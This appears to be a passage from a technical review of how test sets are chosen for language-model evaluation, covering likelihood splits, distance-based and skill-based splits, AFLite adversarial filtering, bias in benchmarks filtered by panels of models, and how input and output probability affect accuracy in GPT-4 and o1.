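Nobody seems to have run the two-by-two design on a likelihood split, but researchers have used similar controls elsewhere. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts, illustrates the problem with wheat detection in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the test countries, it would be harder to detect there even for a model trained on photographs from those countries. The paper also notes that comparing with a random split does not solve the problem, because it changes the test examples.

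Where they had enough data, they therefore replaced some of the training examples with examples from the test distribution and kept the test distribution fixed. On wheat, average accuracy was 63.3% with this mixed training set and 49.6% with the original one. Three other datasets also showed clear gaps, so a lack of similar training examples can reduce accuracy by itself.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a much smaller effect on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The researchers added about half of the new photographs to the training set and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. Either the new photographs were not very different from the old ones, or the model could not learn the differences.

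A method that takes less compute is to fine-tune an already trained model on a few of the difficult examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) did this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, using two older models trained on MNLI and several tests that had lowered their accuracy. For one model, 100 extra examples closed over 90% of the accuracy gap on tests that added "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. Fine-tuning barely helped with spelling errors, so a lack of such examples in training was not the main problem there.

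This makes it hard to predict how much of ELECTRA-large's 8.4-point loss on SNLI comes from difficulty. A random training set contains about 19,300 of the tail pairs, only 3.5% of its examples. Removing such a small share may have little effect, in which case most of the loss would come from difficulty. But if a hundred examples can sometimes close a gap, removing 19,300 could matter.

Studies of current language models have varied the difficulty of the training examples, with conflicting results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples. In the fine-tuning experiments, each training set had 160 examples. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

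supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

If accuracy on the hard questions is 50% without training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy examples gave 80% of the improvement that the hard ones did. In most of the researchers' experiments, this figure was between 70% and 100%. One of their measures of difficulty was question length. Accuracy still fell as the test questions got harder, so most of the difficulty seemed to lie in the questions themselves. The researchers think these models had already learned the relevant skills in pretraining and that a few easy examples were enough to get the models to use them.

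Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing in which θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

They then divided each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. They subtracted each model's accuracy before fine-tuning to remove the effect of the test questions' difficulty. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, in both directions, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also reports losses in both directions for a model trained on mathematics problems.

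The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers defined difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as school grade, mostly had little connection with how hard examples were for models, so "easy" training sets chosen by these measures may have included examples that were hard for models. Likelihood is not a direct measure of difficulty either, and it is unclear which result would apply to a likelihood split.

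Some recent work still compares different test examples without this control. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) defines the generalization gap as accuracy on the trained difficulty levels minus accuracy on harder ones. But the models' accuracy generally declined with difficulty even before training, so such a gap would exist without any failure to generalize.

The closest evidence for SPIDER comes from *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022), which trained and tested two sizes each of T5 and BART, a similar model, on five other semantic parsing datasets. No program appeared in both the training and test sets. On 75% to 87% of the test examples, either all four models were right or all four were wrong. This suggests that difficulty depended mainly on the example and the training set.

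The researchers predicted that an example would be hard if its program contained a small group of connected parts that was missing from the training set, unless the set had a similar group. The best version of this rule for each dataset separated easy examples from hard ones with an AUC of 0.784 to 0.933. Program length did about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.434 to 0.553. Gaps in the training set therefore plausibly cause some of T5-base's errors on SPIDER's tail, but they cannot explain the 7.3 points it lost on questions whose queries had no novel compound.

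## How the method differs from random, adversarial and skill-based selection

A likelihood split is one of several ways to choose a test set from an existing dataset. These methods differ mainly in the criterion they use to pick test examples.

| Method | What decides | What researchers need besides the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Chance | Nothing |
| Likelihood split | How improbable a language model finds the input | A scoring model |
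| Distance-based split | How much the examples differ from the training data | A way to turn each example into numbers |
| Skill-based split | Whether the example requires a particular skill, such as handling long questions | A way to measure that skill |
| Adversarial filtering | Whether a chosen model gets the example wrong | Correct answers and a trained model |

These criteria can lead to different decisions about the same example. The question "Which curlers hail from Saskatoon?" contains improbable words, so a likelihood split would probably hold it out. Its SQL query only selects rows that meet a condition, so a split that tests complicated queries would leave it in the training set. Adversarial filtering would remove it from the dataset if the chosen model usually answered it correctly.

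### Random splits and newly collected data

A random split gives a fair estimate of accuracy on further examples from the same source. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tested how well this estimate holds for data collected separately. For each of seven tasks, they found a new sample that a user would expect the system to handle, such as news from another agency or tweets from a later day.

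They converted most of the scores into error reductions over a simple baseline:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's score and p_b is the baseline's. If guessing scores 50% and the system scores 90%, r is 0.8, so the system makes 80% fewer errors than guessing.

The researchers also made two kinds of deliberately biased split. One tested on the longest sentences. The other aimed for a large Wasserstein distance between the training and test sets, meaning that the points of one set would have to move far to turn it into the other. Finding the most distant test set takes too much computation, so they picked an example at random and tested on its nearest neighbours. They call these splits "adversarial", although they didn't use any model's mistakes to choose the test examples.

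| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Distance-based | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
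| Judging translations (error, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. Distance-based splits overestimated it for four and underestimated it for the other three. Their estimates were the closest on average, with a mean squared difference of 0.011, compared with 0.015 for splits that held out the longest sentences and 0.030 for random splits. The swapped-word task accounts for most of these differences, but the order is the same without it.

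The new samples differed from the old data for various reasons. Søgaard and colleagues note, for instance, that different annotators might explain the part-of-speech result. A random split can also favour the wrong system. In part-of-speech tagging, removing one component of the tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930, a statistically significant improvement.

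Liu and Dorr (2024) later came to a different conclusion in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. They studied morphological segmentation, the task of dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They used word lists in 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. From each list they first set aside some words as new data. They then divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, either at random or by Wasserstein distance, and trained four models on each training set.

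The table shows the best model's F1 scores, which combine the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

| How they chose the new words | How they split the rest | Evaluation set | New words |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random | By distance | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| By distance | At random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| By distance | By distance | 0.67 | 0.59 |

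When the new words were a random sample, random splits predicted the score almost perfectly. The design nearly guarantees this, because two random samples from one list have the same mix of words. When the new words were unlike the rest, random splits overestimated the score by 0.15 on average across the models, and distance-based splits by only 0.09. This agrees with Søgaard and colleagues.

In this study, models trained on random splits also scored higher on the new words in both conditions. With random splits, the ranking of the four models on the evaluation set matched their ranking on the new words slightly more often. For randomly chosen words, the rankings matched in 91.5% of cases against 90.3%, and for distant words in 78.7% against 75.8%. Liu and Dorr do not extend their conclusion to other tasks, and all their data for each language came from one dataset.

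An earlier study of the same task in 11 languages, *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (Liu and Prud'hommeaux, 2022), helps to explain why the results depend so much on the choice of new data. Two of the most important factors were how many word parts the training and test sets shared and how similar the sets were in the number of parts per word. The study also found that the size of a dataset did not necessarily matter much.

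A random split best predicts accuracy on later inputs if those inputs resemble the dataset. A biased split is a better predictor only if its bias resembles how later inputs will differ from the dataset. Using a likelihood split means assuming that they will be rarer. Neither Søgaard and colleagues nor Liu and Dorr tested likelihood splits, so their results do not show whether accuracy on the tail of a dataset predicts accuracy on newly collected text.

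### Distance from the training data

Distance-based splits and likelihood splits can select very different examples. Suppose a tenth of the questions in a dataset are about airports. They share a vocabulary, so a distance-based split might hold out all of them. Most would be ordinary questions, such as "How many flights leave from Boston?", and a likelihood split would keep these in the training set. The likelihood split's test set would be more varied, including questions with odd names, unusual grammar or strange topics.

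Larson and Shah's splytters library, from November 2026, makes it easy to compare many such methods. It contains a function for likelihood splits and 31 splitters, or ways of dividing a dataset. Fourteen are designed to make the test set unlike the training set. Others are designed to make the two sets as similar as possible, which helps measure how much a system gains from near-duplicates.

Larson and Shah tested eight methods of the first kind on five text classification datasets. They used a fixed language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on 70% of the examples. For three of the methods, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost relative to a random split. The minimum cut divides the examples to make the similarities between the two sides as weak as possible.

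| Test set | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples far from the average | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| One side of a minimum cut | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Whole clusters of similar examples | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

Of all the methods, the minimum cut had the largest effect on TREC, a set of questions, but it had no effect on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews. Yet a classifier could tell the two sides of the SST-2 split apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3, but the system classified short and long sentences about equally well.

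A difference between training and test data lowers accuracy only if it matters for the task, as Arora and colleagues' experiment with movie and business reviews suggests. For this reason, Larson and Shah recommend reporting how dissimilar the two sets are as well as the accuracy on each.

Fine-tuned models can also lose accuracy on such splits. On a collection of scanned documents, two models lost between 11.9 and 24.3 points when the test documents were unlike the training documents.

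Larson and Shah's result tables do not include the likelihood split, so they don't show whether it is harder or easier than the other methods on the same data. Larson and Shah recommend always reporting the result on a random split too, because it is easy to pick a convenient splitter.

### Splits that test a named skill

Researchers who suspect a particular weakness can build a split to test for it. Godbole and Jia compared their likelihood splits of SPIDER with three such splits.

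The length split tests on the longest questions.

The template split tests systems on new forms of SQL query. Its builders replace the specific names in each query with placeholders, so that "count the cars with more than 4 cylinders" and "count the students older than 20" have the same template. They put all questions with the same template on the same side of the split.

The third split, called TMCD for "target maximum compound divergence", tests whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. The parts, or atoms, are the smallest elements of a query, such as function names, and compounds consist of several atoms. The split makes the compounds in the test set as different as possible from those in the training set, according to the formula

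divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is compound k's share of all compounds in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. If the shares are identical, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the two sets have no compounds in common, every term is 0 and the divergence is 1.

For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. A compound that makes up half of the test set adds 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training set, 0.34 if it makes up only 1%, and nothing if it is absent.

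The next table shows accuracies on these splits and on the likelihood splits made with GPT-2-medium. Godbole and Jia fine-tuned T5 and two sizes of GPT-2 to write the queries.

| Split of SPIDER | T5-base | T5-small | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| Length | 50.0% | 44.5% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Template | 60.1% | 60.0% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
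| TMCD | 66.2% | 64.1% | 56.2% | 51.4% |
| Likelihood, fine-tuned | 66.0% | 64.2% | 57.2% | 51.8% |
| Likelihood, fine-tuned, length control | 71.3% | 67.3% | 59.9% | 57.3% |
| Likelihood, prompted | 60.6% | 59.7% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| Likelihood, prompted, length control | 73.5% | 68.4% | 64.5% | 58.3% |

On SPIDER, the length split, which tests on long questions, is by far the hardest. Without length control, the fine-tuned likelihood split is about as hard as the TMCD split, and the prompted one is about as hard as the template split. With length control, both likelihood splits are easier than all three skill-based splits.

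Two splits can give similar accuracies and still test different things. The template and TMCD splits depend on the queries, and their questions contain about as many rare words as those in a random split, unlike the questions in the likelihood splits. What the splits test overlaps somewhat, because improbable questions also tend to need new combinations of query parts.

A low score on a skill-based split is easier to interpret than a low score on a likelihood split. If a model does well on a random split and badly on the length split, a researcher might next add longer questions to the training data. A low score on a likelihood split could come from length, vocabulary, query structure or something else, and Godbole and Jia acknowledge that they cannot fully explain it.

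A skill-based split requires a definition of the skill. A program can identify and count the parts of a SQL query, but BoolQ's answers are just "yes" and "no", so a TMCD split of BoolQ would need some other definition of atoms and compounds. A likelihood split needs only the text of the inputs, and it may also include difficulties that nobody has identified.

### How AFLite selects a model's mistakes

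Adversarial filtering removes the examples that a model finds easy. Its best-known algorithm is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a dataset of commonsense problems. Ronan Le Bras and colleagues later studied it in more detail in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They aimed to remove examples that a system can solve through superficial clues, such as the telltale words in SNLI's hypotheses, without having to identify the clues in advance.

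AFLite works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small random part of the dataset, and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Randomly divide the remaining examples into two groups. Train a simple linear classifier on one group and use it to predict the labels of the other. Repeat this many times with new random divisions.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of the predictions for it that were correct.
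4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that their scores reach a threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to the desired size.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the classifiers predict the label of one pair correctly 19 times out of 20. The pair's score is 0.95, so AFLite can remove it. A pair with 9 correct predictions out of 20 scores 0.45 and stays. No classifier predicts a pair it was trained on, so a high score cannot come from memorising that pair.

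AFLite's repeated filtering matters because each removal changes which clues are still useful. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a single round of filtering by one model, keeping the same number of SNLI pairs in both cases. RoBERTa's accuracy was 72.1% after the single round and 62.6% after AFLite.

AFLite was also tested on artificial data in which three quarters of the examples had been deliberately given a clue that let a linear classifier find the answer. AFLite removed many of these examples, and the linear classifier then did poorly. A more flexible classifier could still solve the task from the remaining information, which suggests that AFLite removed the shortcut and left the task intact.

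On SNLI, the effect depended on which model did the filtering:

| Filtering model | Training pairs left | RoBERTa | BERT | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550,000 | 92.6% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| ESIM, an older model | 138,000 | 78.9% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 57.0% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of this, since RoBERTa still got 88.3% when trained on 92,000 random pairs and tested on unfiltered ones.

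The human estimate also fell, but by less. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. It can also keep mislabelled pairs, because a classifier that predicts the right label for such a pair is counted as wrong. But AFLite removed most of the deliberately mislabelled examples in one of the artificial datasets.

AFLite discards easy examples from the whole dataset, so researchers train and test models on the same kind of hard example. A likelihood split keeps every example and uses the common ones for training.

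### What filtering does to comparisons between models

People often use test sets to compare models, and adversarial filtering can distort the comparison. The SNLI results show signs of this, since each model did relatively worse on examples selected because it had failed on them. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on the examples filtered with BERT, but by only 5.6 on those filtered with RoBERTa.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem with 18 models on SNLI, MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. They used each model both as a filter and as a system under test. They changed AFLite to filter the evaluation set separately, using classifiers trained only on training examples. The systems under test still trained on the full training set, so only the choice of test examples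 varied.

Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI questions. No model scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest filter, where guessing would give about 33%.

The models' ranking changed from one filter to another, especially on SNLI and MNLI. Phang and colleagues note that this may partly be noise. When all the scores are close to chance, a few answers can move a model several places. For example, if 1,000 questions remained and 18 models had scores spread evenly between 35% and 45%, neighbouring models would be about 0.6 points apart, while the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points.

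Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers tested it on the set it had filtered. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. Noise does not explain this pattern, because random changes in the order would have moved some of the weaker models up, and no model rose.

SNLI and MNLI have five human labels for each evaluation example, so Phang and colleagues could also check how much the annotators agreed. Stronger filters left examples with lower agreement, while annotators agreed strongly on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round. A comparison on the filtered set therefore depends heavily on examples whose answers people dispute. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for such examples and scoring models on how well they predict the whole range of human answers.

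There is similar but weaker evidence about datasets of questions written to fool a model. In two of the three rounds of ANLI, a dataset like SNLI, people tried to write examples that RoBERTa-large would get wrong. RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance on these rounds, while most other models were close to chance. Phang and colleagues had too few datasets of this type to draw firm conclusions.

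### Benchmarks filtered by groups of models

More recent benchmarks often use several models to filter items. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve and that meet other criteria. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly.

A model on such a panel still has a disadvantage. Suppose model A and three others vote, and a question stays if fewer than half of the four get it right. If exactly one of the other three is right, the question stays when A is wrong and is removed when A is right. Otherwise, A's vote makes no difference. So A's vote can only keep questions it fails or remove questions it passes.

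Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. To measure the loss, Li simulated random panels using stored results from many models. On BigCodeBench, taking part lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on a panel of eight and 0.39 points on a panel of 96. On MMLU, it lowered the score by 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

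The penalty partly carries over when the filtering models are scored on answers that were not used in the vote. When the panel voted on one version of BigCodeBench's instructions and Li scored its members on another, the loss was about a third as large. The penalty can also affect models related to the panel members. When four of the eight members belonged to one family, other models from that family scored about 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

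Li also examined the MMLU questions that remained in the real MMLU-Pro. On these questions, five of the eight filtering models did 1.68 points worse on average than other systems with similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b did 5.36 points worse, while Yi-6B did about a point better than expected. Human reviewers also removed questions from MMLU-Pro, so the filter may not be responsible for the whole difference.

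The order of models changed mostly among weak ones. Li compared 75 models, and 261 of the 2,775 pairs changed order on the surviving questions, compared with 16 to 39 pairs on random selections of the same size. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is what chance would produce. When Li added models derived from the filtering models, 36 changes were clear enough to rule out chance. In all 36, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2, the family with four of the eight votes.

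These filtering models are several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for a benchmark that removed whatever the leading models of 2025 or 2026 got right. Li's proof applies to models of any ability, so the disadvantage should still exist when a small panel does the filtering, though it could be much larger or smaller.

Some recent datasets do the opposite and keep only the items a model gets right. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a set of physics problems from which the researchers removed any that GPT-5 could not solve. They warn that the remaining problems probably favour GPT-5's family of models, but they intend the set for training, where they expect the effect on other models to be negligible.

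*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) refuse to answer. Any bias from this filter should make those families look safer, so the researchers compare them with three models not used in the filtering, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. They reason that a systematic bias would put all five families above those three. The check is useful, but a family could also score higher because it really is safer.

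### Whether a likelihood split penalises its scoring model

A likelihood split also uses a model to choose the test examples, so it might have the same problem. The problem may be smaller here, because the scores don't depend on GPT-2's ability to write the right query. Still, GPT-2 may interpret wording less accurately when it assigns that wording a low probability. A model trained on different text might have an advantage if the same wording was more common in its training data.

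Godbole and Jia tested whether likelihood splits unfairly penalise the scoring model by using GPT-2-medium as both the scoring model and a task model. Its accuracy on SPIDER fell by 12.1 points, from 69.3% on the random split to 57.2% on the fine-tuned likelihood split. The accuracy of T5-base, which had no part in the scoring, fell by 12.6 points. Godbole and Jia conclude that the splits do not unfairly penalise the scoring model.

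The results on the other likelihood splits are less clear. If the method penalised GPT-2-medium, T5-base's lead over GPT-2-medium should be larger on these splits than the 9.3 points on the random split. The lead should also be larger when GPT-2-medium does the scoring than when GPT-2-large does.

| Scoring method | T5-base's lead, scored by GPT-2-medium | T5-base's lead, scored by GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|
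| Fine-tuned | 8.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Fine-tuned, length control | 11.4 points | 10.6 points |
| Prompted | 9.7 points | 11.6 points |
| Prompted, length control | 9.0 points | 8.6 points |

The lead grows on four of the eight splits and shrinks on the other four. The largest increase is 2.3 points, which could easily be chance, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. T5-base's lead also varies between 8.7 and 10.1 points on the three skill-based splits, which were made without GPT-2. There is also no consistent sign that GPT-2-medium does worse on its own splits than on GPT-2-large's.

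The smaller models give a similar result. T5-small leads GPT-2-small by 10.5 points on the random split, 13.8 on the prompted likelihood split scored by GPT-2-medium, and 14.9 on the template split. Since the lead is largest on the template split, the increase on the likelihood split is not clear evidence that scoring with GPT-2-medium penalizes GPT-2.

There is no evidence of a large penalty, but the test covered only one dataset and compared the scoring model's family with only one other. Godbole and Jia did not use GPT-2 as a task model on SNLI or BoolQ. A penalty of one or two points, like some that Li measured, would be hard to detect with 1,034 test questions.

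The task models also ranked in almost the same order on likelihood splits as on random splits. On SPIDER, the order from best to worst was T5-base, T5-small, GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-small on the random split and all eight likelihood splits, except that the two T5 models tied on one likelihood split. On BoolQ, the order was ELECTRA-large, RoBERTa-large, ELECTRA-base and RoBERTa-base on every split. The same order held on SNLI's likelihood splits, but RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-base had the same average on its random splits.

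This order looks much more stable than the one Phang and colleagues found, but the two results are hard to compare. Phang and colleagues ranked 18 models, three of which all had 92.7% accuracy on the unfiltered SNLI examples. A small change can reorder models that are so close. Godbole and Jia ranked only four models per dataset, and many of those were several points apart. The likelihood splits also kept accuracy well above guessing, which makes real differences between models easier to detect.

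A likelihood split also adds less when it ranks models in the same order as a random split. Anyone who only wanted to pick the best of these models would have chosen the same one with a random split. The likelihood split was more informative about how often the chosen model would fail on unusual inputs.

A better test of fairness would use two scoring models, A and B, from different families. Researchers would make one likelihood split with each and test both models on both splits. If L_A is model A's lead over B on the split that A scored, and L_B is its lead on the split that B scored, then

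average penalty = (L_B − L_A) / 2

The models' general abilities and the overall difficulty of the two splits cancel out, so the result is how many points a model loses on average when tested on its own split. For AFLite on SNLI, with RoBERTa as A and BERT as B, this is (9.6 − 5.6) / 2, or 2 points. The published results for likelihood splits are not enough for this calculation, because both scoring models were versions of GPT-2 and only one of them was also a task model.

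## Rare inputs and models used without task training

Godbole and Jia trained every task model on the head of a dataset before testing it on the tail. Most people now use large language models without training them on the task. They write an instruction, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model answers using what it learned when its developer trained it. Researchers can still score a dataset and test a model on the least probable examples, but the result no longer measures how well the model generalizes from training on the head to the tail.

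### Ranking test items without a training set

A likelihood split determines which examples a task model is trained on and which it is tested on. When a model is used without task training, researchers control only the test examples. They rank these by likelihood and compare the model's accuracy in different parts of the ranking.

In some ways this is easier than building a split. Researchers can use a dataset's official test set, and they don't have to swap examples so that every SQL element occurs in training. They can also report accuracy along the whole ranking instead of choosing one cut-off. For example, they could sort SNLI's 10,000 official test pairs by likelihood into five groups of 2,000. At 90% accuracy, each group's standard error would be about 0.7 points, so a three-point difference between the most and least probable groups would be clear. Researchers still need to control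 length and balance the labels, for the same reasons as in a likelihood split.

However, "held out" now means only that the researchers have not trained the model on the tail examples, but its developer may have done so. If the model memorised some of them, the gap between head and tail will look smaller than it is.

A ranking also can't show why accuracy is lower in the tail. Finding out whether tail items are harder or the model has seen too little similar text requires changing the training set, which only the developer could do for a large model. Researchers could run a very small version of this experiment by putting solved examples in the prompt, taken from the head in one run and from the tail in another, and comparing the model's accuracy on the same tail items.

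Finally, it is often unclear which body of text the tail items are rare in. GPT-2's scores reflect the web pages it was trained on in 2019. A question to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability may resemble thousands of pages in a newer model's training data, and developers often keep that data secret. Researchers could score the items with the tested model instead, but many commercial services do not report the probability of a user's text.

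Even when the probabilities are available, training as a chat assistant may have distorted them. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The pretrained version of Gemma-4-31B assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in 77.4% of pairs, and the assistant version in only 58.9%. But the assistant version was right in 88.3% of pairs when the researchers put each sentence in a question about its acceptability and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so its sentence probabilities understated what it could do. Assistant training changed the sentence-probability results of two other large models, from the Llama and Qwen families, by less than two percentage points. The risk of distortion is still another reason to prefer a pretrained version for scoring.

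### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Likelihood splits rank examples by the probability of the input, but a model that writes its answer may also have to produce an improbable output. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of input and output probability separately in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used tasks with a fixed rule, where following the rule correctly gives the right answer however improbable the text is.

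One task used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The English text is the input when a model encodes a sentence and the output when it decodes one, so the researchers could use the same sentences to vary either the input or the output.

They prepared three sets of sentences. The probable set had 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the medium set, they replaced some of the words with improbable ones that kept the sentence grammatical, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the improbable set, they shuffled all the words of the medium sentences except the first and last. For a task that forms a word from the initial letters of other words, they used common and rare words instead of sentences. The table shows GPT-4's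 accuracy at the two extremes.

| Task | What varied | Probable text | Improbable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Decoding from rot-13 | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Putting reversed words back in order | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin to English | Output | 83% | 28% |
| Forming a word from initial letters | Output | 76% | 67% |

Output probability had a clear effect on every task. Input probability had a statistically significant effect when GPT-4 encoded sentences, but not when it reversed them, translated them into Pig Latin or formed words from initials. The encoding result is not very precise, because with 100 sentences in each set, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about five.

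Rot-13 also allows a more direct comparison, because encoding and decoding are the same operation. Each shifts every letter by 13 places, half the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary news sentences from gibberish into English, but correctly encoded only 21% from English into gibberish.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

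The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a model applied the cipher perfectly, P(input | output) would be zero for every wrong answer, and the probability of the output would not matter. A model that applies it imperfectly gives several answers some chance, so the more ordinary answer has an advantage. Suppose the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 0.9 to 0.1, but "own" is 100 times as likely to come next in the sentence. The products are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 100, so "own" is favoured by about 11 to 1. GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about people building a bridge "of their owl". The researchers claim only that models' behaviour should resemble this calculation, not that models carry it out.

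The same thing happens with numbers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30, a number people write more often, and 17% when there were 29. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (November 2026) describes a way to measure such preferences directly. The researchers gave a model coded texts that contained no meaningful evidence about which shift had produced them, so its answers reflected its baseline preference among shifts.

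These results suggest that ranking examples by their inputs alone can miss an important source of errors. SPIDER's likelihood splits ignore the SQL query, but a model that writes queries may have more trouble with an unusual query than with an unusual question. Researchers could also score the correct query and report accuracy for each combination of common and rare questions and queries. Scoring the answers would matter much less on SNLI and BoolQ, where the answers are a few fixed labels.

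However, these effect sizes do not apply to rare utterances, because the improbable sentences are scrambled words that nobody would write, while the tail of a dataset is mostly meaningful text. The medium set is a better comparison. In the encoding task, GPT-4's accuracy on that set was 10%, about the same as on the scrambled sentences.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on some of the same tasks. The model decoded 92% of the ciphers correctly when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. It was much more accurate on this task than GPT-4, which scored 51% and 13%, but it was no less sensitive to probability, with a gap of 45 points compared with GPT-4's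 38.

o1 improved on GPT-4 more for rare versions of tasks than for common ones. GPT-4 translated into the usual form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant of similar complexity with 23% accuracy. o1 had similar results on common and rare versions. It formed words from the first letters of a list with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But a difference can be hard to detect when scores are this high, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

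Another sign of difficulty was that o1 tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable. This held in all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability. They did not vary the input's probability, so the study does not show whether the small effect it had on GPT-4's encoding persisted in o1.

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a small trial of DeepSeek-R1 on a similar cipher. The model decoded a message correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly included the objection that the result "does not make sense in English". When the researchers asked it to encode a message, its intermediate steps were right but its final answer was wrong. Both observations fit a bias towards probable outputs, but they come from individual examples.

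Other studies have changed the wording of problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that changing the vocabulary of logic problems exposed errors, which it attributes to poor generalization. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems. Performance dropped by over 20% when they replaced the standard wording of a problem with a disguised version. Besides changing how common the words are, a disguise hides the fact that the problem is a well-known puzzle, so a model can no longer rely on a remembered solution.

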